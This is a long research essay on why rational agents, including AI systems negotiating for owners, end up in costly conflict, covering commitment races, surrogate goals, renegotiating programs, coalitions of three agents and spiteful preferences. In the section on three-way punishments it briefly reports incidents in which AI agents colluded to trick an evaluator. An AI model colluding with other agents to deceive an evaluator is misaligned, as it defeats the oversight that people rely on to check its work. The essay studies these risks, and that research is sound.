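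In the only equilibrium that treats A and B alike, both choose at random. If B insists with probability *p*, A expects 0.55 − 0.15*p* from insisting and 0.5 − 0.05*p* from accepting. These are equal when *p* is 1/2, so each side insists half the time. They therefore fight a quarter of the time, even though neither has hidden any fact about its strength, costs or goals. Each gets 0.475 on average, compared with 0.5 from a peaceful split.

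Rational agents that are not in equilibrium can do worse. Suppose each thinks the other will insist with probability 0.4. Each then expects 0.49 from insisting and 0.48 from not insisting, so both insist and war is certain. Clifton's central example of this kind of failure is incompatible commitments, in which each side binds itself to a demand and the demands cannot all be met. Better disclosure or more credible promises do not remove this failure, because each agent may still have to commit before it knows what the other has committed to.

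A and B could agree to toss a coin for the larger share, and the toss would be worth 0.5 to each. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) raises the objection that the two sides may disagree about what would happen without such an agreement. If A thinks B will insist less than a third of the time, A expects more than 0.5 from insisting and refuses the coin. If B thinks the same about A, both refuse. Asking them what they expect may not help, since each can strengthen its position by claiming to be sure that the other will give way.

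### The race to commit first

Suppose A can bind itself to insist, and B sees this before it chooses. B accepts, because 0.45 is better than war. Committing first is therefore worth 0.1 more than committing second. If A could choose any demand, it could ask for almost 0.6 and take nearly all the gains from peace.

The economist Thomas Schelling described this advantage in 1956. According to Bastianello and Ismail, he argued that a bargainer may benefit from an irreversible commitment that acts as a threat, but he did not make entirely clear whether the two sides move in turn or at the same time. If they move in turn, the first to commit wins the larger share, but if they move at the same time, both may commit and fight.

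Slantchev gives a political version, in which leaders claim that part of a dispute is not negotiable and make the claim credible by limiting their own ability to compromise. For example, they could require a referendum that would probably reject any deal that made concessions. If both sides do this, negotiations are almost certain to fail. Some stakes that look indivisible can therefore be divided, but each side has committed itself to demanding the whole.

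The economist Vincent Crawford formalized Schelling's idea in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). Two bargainers who know each other's preferences each decide whether to try to commit to a demand, without knowing how much they would lose by backing down. If both try and then both find they would lose too much by backing down, they fail to agree, even though each made a reasonable decision.

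*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) applies the idea to AI systems. It argues that an agent that judges every action purely by its expected consequences will threaten others whenever it expects the threat to work. Such an agent will also give in to a credible threat, even an unfair one, unless giving in would invite more threats later. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to. The order in which the agents learn of each other's commitments matters more than the order in which they make them.

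The race is dangerous because it rewards agents for deciding early, when they know least. Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who see this danger may not wait, because each gains by committing sooner, although all would be better off if they all thought for longer. An agent may therefore make its most important commitments before it is wise enough to make them well.

Kokotajlo also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that AI systems could make drastic commitments much more easily, by altering their own code, and could make them more believable. Some might also be hard to retaliate against, and reputation might restrain them less. He is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

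### Why reading programs does not settle the choice

In a program game, a program can insist on its demand even after reading that the other is sure to insist, because the players have to write their programs before they know what the other side is writing. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this failure with two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. The assistants' owners prefer different times, but both would rather meet at a bad time than not at all.

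The same reasoning applies to the insist-or-accept example. Suppose A thinks B may submit a flexible program, which accepts if A's program is "always insist" and otherwise insists. Against the flexible program, "always insist" gets A 0.55, and any other program gets at most 0.45. If B's program is itself "always insist", A gets 0.4 by always insisting and at most 0.45 with any other program. If A is sure B will submit one of these two programs, it should always insist as long as the flexible program is more than one-third likely. B may reason in the same way. Both then submit "always insist", and they fight even though each program can read the other.

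Each side could instead submit a rule that gives the best reply to whatever the other does, insisting if the other accepts and accepting if the other insists. If both submit this rule, the rules are consistent with either side getting the larger share, so they don't determine an outcome. Bastianello and Ismail treat such cases as disagreements and, in their basic model, give both players the worst payoff in the game. They note that players could toss a coin instead, but would need to have agreed on that beforehand.

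Suppose instead that each side refuses to submit a program until it has read the other's. If both hold to this, the dispute stays open. Either side can end the wait by binding itself to insist and showing the other its code. That side then gets 0.55, and the side that reads first gets 0.45. The ability to read a rival's commitments can therefore be a disadvantage, and an agent may prefer not to look until it has committed itself.

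*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If each needs even a short time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent can resist this pressure by not simulating its rival until it has made its own commitment. The author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still claims that the proposal would stop a slight overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. Most of the other remedies share this more modest aim.

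### Layers of commitment and standards of fairness

Clifton suggests that agents could make commitments in layers. If their first commitments are incompatible, they try a second bargaining process, and if that fails, a third. In the example, if A and B both insist, they could play the game again before fighting. If each insisted half the time in both rounds, the chance of war would fall from 1/4 to 1/16.

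But the second round changes what both sides should do in the first. If both insist, they now go on to a second round worth 0.475 to each instead of a war worth 0.4. Accepting when the other side insists yields only 0.45, so both do better to insist in the first round. They then play the second round as they would have played the original game, and the chance of war is still 1/4. Adding more rounds doesn't help, for the same reason, unless the last one is certain to prevent war. A coin toss for the larger share in the last round would prevent war, but both sides would have to agree to it in advance.

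A shared standard of fairness would prevent incompatible demands. Two equal sides might both regard half as fair and not insist on more. Sides that differ have several plausible standards to choose from. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as asking for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which chooses the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain.

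Suppose a war would leave both sides with nothing. A values a share of the stake in proportion to its size, and B values a share at the square root of its size. The Nash solution gives A about 0.67 of the stake, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 0.62. If A insists on its Nash share and B insists on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share, their demands add up to about 1.05 times the stake. Two agents that only want to resist unfair treatment would then destroy the whole stake because they disagree about a twentieth of it.

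Agents could reduce the damage by refusing unfair demands only some of the time. Clifton mentions a solution of this kind, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, for agents with different standards of fairness. In the example, suppose B regards an equal split as fair and A demands 0.55. If B accepts 65% of the time and fights otherwise, A expects 0.65 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.4975. This is slightly less than the 0.5 A would get by asking for half, so A has no reason to demand more. If A demands 0.55 anyway, war follows 35% of the time instead of always. To deter a demand for 0.6, B would have to refuse at least half the time.

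A commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda argues that smart agents would use graded refusal and that this solves the problem. The agenda's author replies that the policy deters only a rival that knew about it before committing. If A had already bound itself to demand 0.55 because it expected B to give in, B's refusals would come too late to change A's demand and would only leave both sides worse off. This seems right to me, although graded refusal still does less damage than a fixed demand when the two sides have different standards of fairness.

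### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents play that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever they would otherwise have done. It lets the sides make a clash less harmful without agreeing on who should get what.

The earliest version is the surrogate goal, in which an agent cares about something harmless so that others will threaten that instead of something valuable. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later gave safe Pareto improvements a formal theory.

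In the earlier example, A threatens to attack B unless B hands over 0.3. Before any threat, B could adopt the goal of preventing A from running a certain pointless simulation, and care about this exactly as much as preventing an attack. A can then threaten to run the simulation, and B will give in as readily as it would to the threat of attack. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, nothing that B's owner values is lost. A has a reason to switch to this threat if running the simulation is slightly less bad for A than attacking. It should not be much less bad, though, or A would have more reason to make threats.

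*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) compares this with a commitment never to give in to threats. Unlike that commitment, a surrogate goal does not harm the side making the threat or require anyone to assess the two sides' bargaining positions. But A has to believe that B really has the surrogate goal, which is one reason being able to read B's code could help. If A ignores the new goal, perhaps out of incompetence, B may have changed its behaviour for nothing.

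Another method replaces the whole game with a symbolic one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede, because swerving is always better for it. The players agree to choose between tokens that stand for "dare" and "swerve", and bind themselves to carry out a real outcome and a payment for each combination of tokens.

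| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if only player 1 chooses the "dare" token, player 2 concedes in the real game and player 1 pays it 3 of the 8. If both choose "dare", a lottery makes them both dare in the real game with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise.

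Every payoff *v* in the original game becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. No payoff falls, and each player faces the same trade-offs as before. For example, in the equilibrium where both randomize, each dares one time in six in both games. Since the players have no reason to play the new game differently, they should prefer it even if they disagree about how they would have played the original.

This method cannot improve the insist-or-accept game, because the three peaceful outcomes there are already efficient. They use up the whole stake, so neither side's payoff from them can rise without the other's falling. Improving only the war payoff would change the trade-offs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that for two players who can also destroy some of their own payoff, no improvement of this kind exists when the game has two or more different efficient outcomes. (They first remove choices that a rational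 player would never make.)

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues take a different approach, which does not require the sides to agree on a new game beforehand. Each side submits a program that contains a default, the program it would otherwise have used, and a procedure for renegotiating:

1. The program checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If it does not, the program follows its default.
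2. If both renegotiate, each works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement on it, they carry out the improvement. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

Being willing to renegotiate need not weaken an agent's bargaining position, because its default still makes the same demand. If the other side does not renegotiate or proposes something different, the outcome is the same as before, and if the proposals match, both do at least as well. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each player therefore always does at least as well, by its own estimate, with a renegotiating version of its program as with the original. They assume that players are certain the other side will not punish a program for being able to renegotiate, and that players choose to renegotiate when indifferent.

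The original problem then returns, because the sides also have to propose the same improvement. A may insist on getting 0.55 while B insists on getting 0.55 itself. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on how the other program chooses its own. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. The two sides have no reason to bargain over this rule, because each can adjust its set to produce the same result under a different rule.

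Under a further assumption about punishment, every player gets at least the lowest payoff it receives in any efficient outcome. In the example, the efficient outcomes give each side between 0.45 and 0.55, so each gets at least 0.45, even if both insist. They could each get 0.45 by splitting nine-tenths of the stake equally and destroying the rest.

To see why A would accept this minimum, suppose A adds to its set every outcome that gives B 0.45 and A between 0.45 and 0.55. None of these gives B more than accepting A's demand would, so A does not appear to reward B for insisting. If B does the same with the roles reversed, the two additions overlap only where each side gets 0.45, which both prefer to war.

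A may not want to go further, because if it also agreed to accept an equal split, a B that would have let A have 0.55 could hold out for 0.5. Whether A should take that risk depends on how likely it thinks B is to give way. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that for some beliefs, rational players end up only slightly above the minimum, even if they renegotiate for many rounds and improve the outcome each time. Each side expects the other to concede almost everything by the last round, so each offers only a little more at a time.

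The guarantee also depends on what each side can demand. If each could demand the whole stake, the worst efficient outcome for either would be to get nothing. The guaranteed minimum would then be 0, less than the 0.4 that each expects from war, so the guarantee would not prevent the war. It would still prevent a war that is worse for both sides than surrender, such as one that destroys them both.

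### When cheaper conflict invites harder demands

Agents may make harder demands if they expect a less harmful outcome when their demands clash. The following table shows how the insist-or-accept example changes as clashes become less harmful, assuming both sides play the equilibrium that treats them alike.

| Payoff to each if both insist | Chance that each insists | Chance of a clash | Average payoff to each |
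|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 50% | 25% | 0.475 |
| 0.42 | 63% | 39% | 0.469 |
| 0.44 | 83% | 69% | 0.458 |
| 0.45 | 100% | 100% | 0.450 |

The first row is the original game, and the last is the minimum that renegotiation guarantees. Once insisting can't leave a side worse off than accepting, both always insist. Each clash now destroys half as much as war did, but clashes happen four times as often, so the average loss doubles from 0.05 to 0.1. If the sides had kept insisting only half the time, renegotiation would have raised the average payoff from 0.475 to 0.4875. A change that would help both sides if their demands stayed the same can therefore hurt them both by changing those demands.

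This also casts doubt on the assumption that the other side will not respond badly when a program adds the minimum to its set. If A's program will always accept 0.45 each, B risks less by refusing everything except its favourite outcome, so B may respond to A's addition by accepting fewer outcomes than it otherwise would.

The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this objection in its agenda and expects agents to take part in a safe Pareto improvement only if doing so does not encourage higher demands. It proposes two possible conditions. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demand whether or not the other side takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demand whether or not it *expects* the other side to take part. The agenda leaves open which condition agents would require.

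The basic renegotiating program satisfies participation independence, because its default stays the same whatever the other side submits. The outcome in the last row of the table could still occur, because an owner who expected the rival to renegotiate could write a harder default from the start. Foreknowledge independence would prevent this but is harder to check. B could test A's program by giving it different beliefs about whether B will renegotiate, but this would not show what A's owner expected when writing it.

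The effect of a surrogate goal on an agent's demands may depend on when the agent adopts it. If the agent adopts the goal before deciding what to demand, it cares about the surrogate threat as much as it would have cared about the real one, so conflict looks just as bad. If it sets its demands first, knowing that it will later adopt a harmless goal to absorb the threats, it has less reason to be moderate.

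The two sides can also avoid the destruction of war while keeping a clash just as bad for each of them, by paying an outside party instead of fighting. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that players sell that party a financial contract whose payout depends on which tokens they choose. Suppose A and B use tokens for "insist" and "accept", and sell an investor a contract that pays 0.2 if both choose "insist". At the original one-in-four chance of that outcome, the contract is worth 0.05, so each side receives 0.025 from the sale. If both choose "insist", they split the stake equally without fighting and each pays the investor 0.1. Each then has 0.425, which is 0.025 more than after a war. Every other outcome is also better by 0.025, so neither side has a reason to insist more often than before.

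The investor has to trust the two sides not to collude. If A and B secretly agreed to always choose "accept", they could keep the 0.05 and never pay anything back. A cautious investor would therefore pay less for the contract or demand to inspect both programs first.

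## Agents acting for others, and conflicts among three or more

The examples so far involved two sides, each a single decision-maker that bore the costs of war and collected the gains. Jackson and Morelli's survey drops these assumptions and adds two causes of war to Fearon's three, neither of which requires hidden facts about strength. One arises when the person who decides on war has different interests from the people who bear its costs. The other arises when three or more parties bargain and, whatever agreement they reach, some group of them can gain by abandoning it.

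### Leaders who gain when their side loses

Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* measures a leader's interest in war by political bias, which is the leader's share of what the country would win divided by the leader's share of what it puts at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 judges a war as the whole country would. A leader's gains can include glory or a better chance of re-election, and a leader who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1.

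In one of their examples, two equally strong countries each have a wealth of 100. A war costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. Each country is equally likely to win, so it loses 10 on average. But suppose each leader bears 1% of their country's losses and takes 2% of its gains, which is a bias of 2. Each leader then expects to gain 0.4 (2% of 20, from an even chance of winning 40) and lose 0.3 (1% of 30, from the 10 plus an even chance of losing 40). Because both leaders expect to come out 0.1 ahead, neither wants a settlement, and they fight even if they know everything about each other and can make binding promises.

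If only one leader is biased, the other country can buy peace. A payment of 5 is enough, since the biased leader's 2% of it is worth 0.1, and an unbiased leader would pay up to 10. Two unbiased leaders can always settle if their agreements are binding. The paper's formulas also imply that a settlement exists whenever the two biases multiply to 1 or less, so a leader with a bias of 0.5 can offset one with a bias of 2. Jackson and Morelli offer this as an explanation of why democracies rarely fight each other, assuming their leaders are usually less biased. They leave testing to later work and note that a democracy can also have a biased leader.

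The war between the two biased leaders is a costly conflict only if their citizens count as parties to it. Each country's other citizens could save almost 10 by paying their leader slightly more than 0.1 to keep the peace. Jackson and Morelli accept that war would not happen if everyone could make such payments and binding commitments. They suggest in their survey that a country unable to make this contract with its leader may face a kind of commitment problem. For example, a leader who has taken one payment can ask for another next year.

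### Choosing a warlike delegate on purpose

Citizens may want a biased leader because such a leader gets better terms. The table shows what each country gains or loses on average, compared with peace without payments, if each can choose a leader with a bias of 1 or 2. In these calculations, a threatened country pays the least that will prevent war.

| | B's leader has a bias of 1 | B's leader has a bias of 2 |
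|---|---|---|
| A's leader has a bias of 1 | 0, 0 | −5, 5 |
| A's leader has a bias of 2 | 5, −5 | −10, −10 |

This has the same structure as the insist-or-accept game, since each country wants to be the only one with a warlike leader. Jackson and Morelli show that there is always an equilibrium without war if the countries know the stakes when they choose.

War can return if countries choose their leaders before they know the stakes. Suppose A chooses first, and the winner of a war will take 40 with probability 0.9 and 60 otherwise. A's best choice is a leader with a bias of 3. In the likely case, this leader extracts a payment of 10 from B. In the other case, the leader demands at least about 17, which is more than B will pay, so the countries fight. A gains 8 on average. A leader with a bias of 2 would never cause a war but would gain A only 5.5 on average. Jackson and Morelli conclude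 that enforceable treaties may indirectly cause wars, because a warlike leader is useful to citizens only if other countries can buy peace.

A company or state faces the same choice when it sets the goals of an AI system that will negotiate for it. Developers may train the system long before a dispute arises, so they too may have to choose its goals without knowing the stakes. A warlike delegate extracts payments only from rivals who believe it is warlike, and readable code makes its warlike goals easier to prove.

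Readable code also allows a remedy. Each side could send a delegate that has a bias of 1 if the rival's delegate is the same kind, and 2 otherwise. If both do this, there is no war and no payment. A side that sent an unconditionally warlike delegate would then lose 10 instead of gaining 5.

Some delegates may be biased unintentionally, for instance because developers rewarded a system for gaining territory but forgot to penalise damage. Inspection helps most in this case, since the system's own side has good reason to find and remove the bias.

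### Reading the delegate but not its principal

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Cooper and colleagues note that program games can model principals who design AI agents, or even people who write prompts for a language model to carry out. But the code does not show whether the principal will later replace it.

If governments can replace their delegates easily and in secret, one that plans to break a treaty will send the same delegate as one that plans to keep it, so reading the delegate doesn't help a rival tell them apart. Duclaux and colleagues compare their result on undetectable deviations to the economist Bengt Holmström's principle that an extra signal can improve a contract only if it carries information about the agent's conduct beyond what the outcome already reveals.

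The delegate's code is evidence about the principal when replacing the delegate is difficult or visible. In the treaty example, suppose B has a probability *d* of noticing a replacement in time to break the agreement too. A's government then expects 0.7 − 0.3*d* from replacing its delegate and 0.5 from keeping the agreement, so it does better by keeping the agreement if *d* is above 2/3. If replacing the delegate also lowers A's expected value by 0.1, *d* only has to be above 1/3. B may therefore learn more by monitoring the people and machines that can change the delegate than by reading its code more closely.

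A principal can also use an inspectable delegate to bind itself. Suppose only a delegate with a bias of 1 can launch A's weapons, and A's leader cannot override it. The leader's interest in war then no longer matters, and B can check this if it can see both the delegate's code and the launch controls. A biased leader has no reason to install such a delegate, so a legislature or an earlier government would have to do it.

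The drawback of a delegate that nobody can override is that nobody can correct it if its goals are faulty. A public waiting period is a reasonable compromise. If A can change its delegate only after a month's notice, B will notice in time, so *d* is 1 and A gains nothing by switching to a delegate that breaks the treaty, but A can still repair a faulty delegate.

### Three agents and one stake

Suppose A, B and C divide a stake worth 1, and any two of them can seize all of it from the third at a joint cost of *k*. If C's share is *c*, A and B have 1 − *c* between them. Attacking C would leave them with 1 − *k*, so they gain by attacking whenever *c* is larger than *k*. The same is true of the other pairs, so a division is safe only if no share is larger than *k*. If *k* is below 1/3, at least one of the three shares must be larger than *k*, so no division is safe.

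If *k* is 0.1 and the agents split the stake equally, B and C can attack A and get 0.45 each instead of 0.33. All three would prefer a peaceful division that gave A 0.04 and the others 0.48 each. But this division isn't safe either, because A could offer B 0.6 to join it in attacking C and keep 0.3 for itself.

The survey by Jackson and Morelli describes three equally strong countries in a conflict with what game theorists call an empty core, meaning that some group would overturn any possible outcome. Jackson and Morelli conclude that full information, a divisible stake and enforceable agreements do not rule out war among three or more countries, and they call the subject relatively unexplored.

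An empty core does not prove that anyone will fight, because whether a war follows depends on the order in which the agents make offers and bind themselves. For example, once B and C have bound themselves to each other, they can demand that A give up its share, and A loses no more by agreeing than by refusing. The danger of war is greatest when B fears that C will accept a better offer from A, because B then has a reason to attack before that offer arrives.

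The result also depends on how reliably two agents beat one. If a pair wins everything only with probability 2/3, in proportion to its numbers, it expects at most 2/3 from attacking, so an equal split is safe even if *k* is 0. Jackson and Morelli similarly find that countries have no reason to form alliances when wealth does not affect who wins. When the richer side always wins, countries may ally to attack, or to defend themselves against a larger country. Three AI developers would face this danger if a modest lead in computing power were decisive, since any two could get that lead by pooling their hardware.

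The same arithmetic applies within a single side. If three factions divide the proceeds of a settlement by majority vote, two of them can always vote to take the third's share. The survey suggests that peace between Israelis and Palestinians is hard to reach partly because each side has many factions. An AI delegate that takes new instructions from each new majority has the same problem, and a rival reading its code would learn only what the current majority wants.

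### Punishments that stop one deviator but not two

The theorems on conditional commitment do not solve this problem. The folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues covers two players. Tennenholtz's theorem and the conditional disclosure theorem cover more players, but they guard only against a player that changes its program alone.

Suppose all three agents submit a program that keeps the equal split and, if one agent submits anything else, joins the other agent in seizing the deviator's share. An agent that deviates alone gets nothing. But if B and C both switch to a program that attacks A, only A's program is left to punish them, and it cannot stop two attackers. DiGiovanni and Clifton's proof specifies a punishment only when exactly one player deviates.

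*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) describes a game with this weakness for any number of players. Each chooses 0 or 1. If at most one player chooses 1, everybody gets 0. If two or more choose 1, they get 1 each and everyone else loses 1. When everyone chooses 0, no player gains by switching alone, but any two gain by switching together. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) also considers only deviations by single players. It leaves open how to treat coalitions, including whether their members would share information.

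AI agents have already acted together in ways that seemed individually irrational. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents cooperated to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. These agents were not working for rival owners, so the incidents are weak evidence about whether agents with rival owners would do the same.

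### What a three-way agreement would need

If all three agents bind themselves never to attack, and nobody can release them, no pair can form. Two would be enough, because every pair includes at least one of them. But two agents that can bind themselves this way can also bind themselves to attack the third, which gives them 0.45 each instead of 0.33. All three therefore have to sign before any two make a separate deal.

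The three agents have a reason to sign early. If each pair is equally likely to form, each agent has a 2/3 chance of being in the winning pair and expects 2/3 × 0.45 = 0.3 of the stake, which is less than the third it would get by signing. But an agent that is more than about 74% sure of being in the winning pair will refuse to sign. Two agents can both be that sure without either being mistaken, for instance if everyone expects C to be left out.

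The agreement does not require a new kind of commitment. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* notes that individual parties' conditional commitments can together be equivalent to one unconditional commitment by all of them. For example, three programs that each keep the peace once they see that the other two will do the same have, in effect, made a treaty.

An agent can also protect itself by making an attack less profitable. If A binds itself to destroy 0.24 of the stake when attacked, B and C would get 0.66 between them, less than the two-thirds they already have. A would lose its share anyway, so it loses nothing more by carrying out the threat. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) uses a stricter test, under which the remaining players can credibly threaten a coalition only if their response leaves them no worse off than before. A's threat fails this test because A ends up with nothing,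 so A would need binding code to make it believable.

At least one program has been designed to be safe against groups. Freaky Fairness, proposed in an online post, is meant for many players who can read each other's code. It treats exact copies of itself as friends and all other programs as enemies. If there are only friends, it calculates what each group of players could secure by itself, then divides the gains by the Shapley value, which pays players according to what they add to the groups they might join. The post claimed that if every player used the program, the result would be a strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group can gain by switching together. A reply, *Freaky unfairness*, argues that this is false. The claim does fail in the three-agent example, where the Shapley value gives each agent a third and a pair can get more by attacking. No other program could succeed there, because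 no division is safe.

*Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) reports that equilibria from which no group can gain by deviating together generally do not exist, and it studies a weaker kind that always does. One version is the outcome that leaves groups the least to gain by deviating. In the example this is the equal split, from which each member of an attacking pair gains about 0.117. If each agent had already deposited 0.12 with an outside party that would keep attackers' deposits, no pair would attack.

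Three agents might instead rely on a trusted mediator that privately advises each of them what to do. According to *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators*, players can replace a mediator by talking among themselves if there are more than three times as many players as potential deviators. With fewer players this is not always possible, so protecting against two agents deviating together may require at least seven agents if they can only talk. Programs that can read and bind each other have stronger tools.

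Which pairs can form also depends on who can read whom, because two attackers have to trust each other to share what they seize. Suppose *k* is 0.1 and only A and B can read each other. Any division that gives C no more than 0.1 is then safe, so C may lose most of its share because it is opaque. If A can form a pair with either of the others but B and C cannot trust each other, every safe division gives A at least 0.8. B and C could improve their position by becoming readable to each other, but then all three pairs could form and no division would be safe.

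## Spiteful, punitive and conflict-valuing preferences

In the examples so far, each party has wanted as much of the stake as possible and has not cared about its rival's losses. An AI system might instead want its rival to suffer, or want to fight. Clifton calls such preferences conflict-prone. Inspection could reveal them. Commitment could hold an agent to a bargain despite them, but only if some peaceful outcome is still better than war for both sides.

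### What each preference values

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. A spiteful agent may target everyone, a particular group, or only those who have done something wrong. An unforgiving agent would rather punish a rival indefinitely than accept any settlement but its own. A conflict-valuing agent wants to fight regardless of what it wins or who gets hurt.

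Two other preferences can produce similar behaviour. Some agents care whether they are ahead of their rivals. A risk-seeking agent prefers a gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average payoff. The agents differ in what they might accept instead of a war.

| Preference | What the agent values | What it might accept instead of war |
|---|---|---|
| Spite | The rival's loss | A division that leaves the rival hardly better off than war would |
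| Unforgiving | Its own settlement or, failing that, punishment | Only that settlement |
| Conflict-valuing | The fight itself | A large enough payment, or a harmless contest if that counts as a fight |
| Standing | Being ahead | A division that puts it ahead |
| Risk-seeking | The chance of winning everything | A draw for the whole stake |

Spite and concern for standing are the hardest to tell apart. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.7 to its own share and 0.3 to its lead over its rival. Its lead is its own share minus the rival's, so its payoff is its own share minus 0.3 times the rival's. An agent that does not care about standing but mildly wants its rival to lose could have exactly the same payoffs. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) uses this formula, taken from Morgan and Steglitz, and calls the weight on the rival's share the "degree of spite". An agent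 that cares only about its rank differs from a spiteful one, because it gains nothing by harming a rival that is already behind.

Concern for standing can also make an agent take risks. Miettinen (2019) models bargainers whose dislike of being behind makes them willing to gamble when they are. In a laboratory experiment, bargainers escalated a dispute more often when the outcome of escalation was riskier, as the model predicts. But disagreements were rarer when escalation cost more.

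### Punishment as a means

An agent may punish without having any of these preferences. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (Watson, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes punishment, which harms someone in order to change their behaviour, from spite, in which the harm is the goal. It illustrates this with two earlier experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to take away a partner's access to food if the partner had stolen it. When a partner had more food, capuchin monkeys were equally likely to take away its access however it had got the food. Watson and colleagues describe the capuchins as spiteful, although a dislike of having less than a partner would also explain their behaviour.

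One way to test for spite is to remove every chance of deterring anyone. In Watson and colleagues' experiment, 346 people recruited online could spend one point to add three points to a partner's score or subtract three. They knew that the partner was anonymous and could not respond. On the whole they leaned towards generosity, but less so when told that other players had been spiteful. Many earlier experiments that found more spite let people harm others without losing anything themselves, or let them choose only between doing harm and doing nothing.

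This test can mislead when an agent can bind itself. Suppose A commits to punishing anyone who breaks a treaty, because it expects the threat to prevent breaches. If B breaks the treaty anyway, A carries out the punishment even when nobody else will know. A vengeful agent would do the same. To tell them apart, B could offer A full compensation on terms that would not encourage later breaches. An agent that wanted only to deter would have been glad to leave itself free to accept such an offer, while a vengeful agent would still want B to suffer.

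It is hard to say whether an agent that harms only those who broke a norm is spiteful, because it may never harm anybody if everyone follows the norm. On Macé and colleagues' definition, it is spiteful if it wants harm to the offender for its own sake. People often seem to want this. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Jackson and others, which found evidence that people do not consciously consider deterrence when they take revenge, and may take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence.

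A vengeful agent can bargain like any other before a war and become impossible to bargain with during one. If A and B each see the other as the aggressor, the first battle gives each a reason to want the other harmed. Both may foresee that they will be unable to stop fighting, which makes them more reluctant to start. Vengeful agents might therefore fight fewer but longer wars.

The danger of punitive preferences also depends on whom the agent counts as an offender. *David Althaus's Shortform* warns that fanatics may think it good to inflict extreme suffering on "wrongdoers", who could include everyone who rejects their ideology. With a category that broad, an agent that punishes only norm-breakers is hardly different from one that is spiteful towards almost everybody.

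A rule against rewarding wrongdoers can have the same effect as a wish to hurt them. In *Fairness preferences as a cause of inefficient war* (Lehmann 2022), a leader who wants to be re-elected must either buy off an enemy, such as a terrorist group, or hunt it down. Some voters feel strongly that the enemy deserves punishment, not a reward, so they object to the payment that would bring peace even if it costs less than a war.

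### Spite in the bargaining model

The following calculation is an original extension of Fearon's model, not a published result. Suppose each side values its own payoff minus a fixed fraction of its rival's. This fraction, the spite weight, is *a* for A and *b* for B. A side with a weight of 0.5 would accept a loss of 1 to make its rival lose more than 2. Each side weighs the costs of war the same way it weighs shares of the stake.

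If A gets *x* in a peaceful division, it values the outcome at *x* − *a*(1 − *x*). It values war at

(*p* − *cA*) − *a*(1 − *p* − *cB*).

A therefore prefers the division to war when

*x* > *p* − (*cA* − *a* × *cB*)/(1 + *a*).

Spite affects A's minimum in two ways, both of which Macé and colleagues describe. It makes war feel cheaper, because A subtracts part of B's losses from its own. It also makes winning more attractive, because B then gets nothing, so the cost of war is smaller relative to what is at stake. The same steps for B show that it prefers the division to war when

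*x* < *p* + (*cB* − *b* × *cA*)/(1 + *b*).

Subtracting A's minimum from B's maximum gives the width of the bargaining range:

(*cA* + *cB*)(1 − *ab*) / ((1 + *a*)(1 + *b*)).

The table shows the result when A would win with probability 0.6 and fighting costs each side 0.1.

| A's spite weight | B's spite weight | A's share in the bargaining range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.200 |
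| 0.5 | 0 | 0.57 to 0.70 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.66 to 0.70 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 1 | none | 0 |

The bargaining range vanishes only when the product of the two weights reaches 1. A selfish agent's weight is 0, so a spiteful agent facing a selfish one always has something to gain from peace. If B is selfish, it will let A have up to 0.7, since the remaining 0.3 is what B would expect from war. At that division A is 0.2 richer than it would be after a war and B is no better off, so even a very spiteful A prefers it. If B is also spiteful, it resents A's gain and needs more than 0.3 to accept, but A resents any gain to B.

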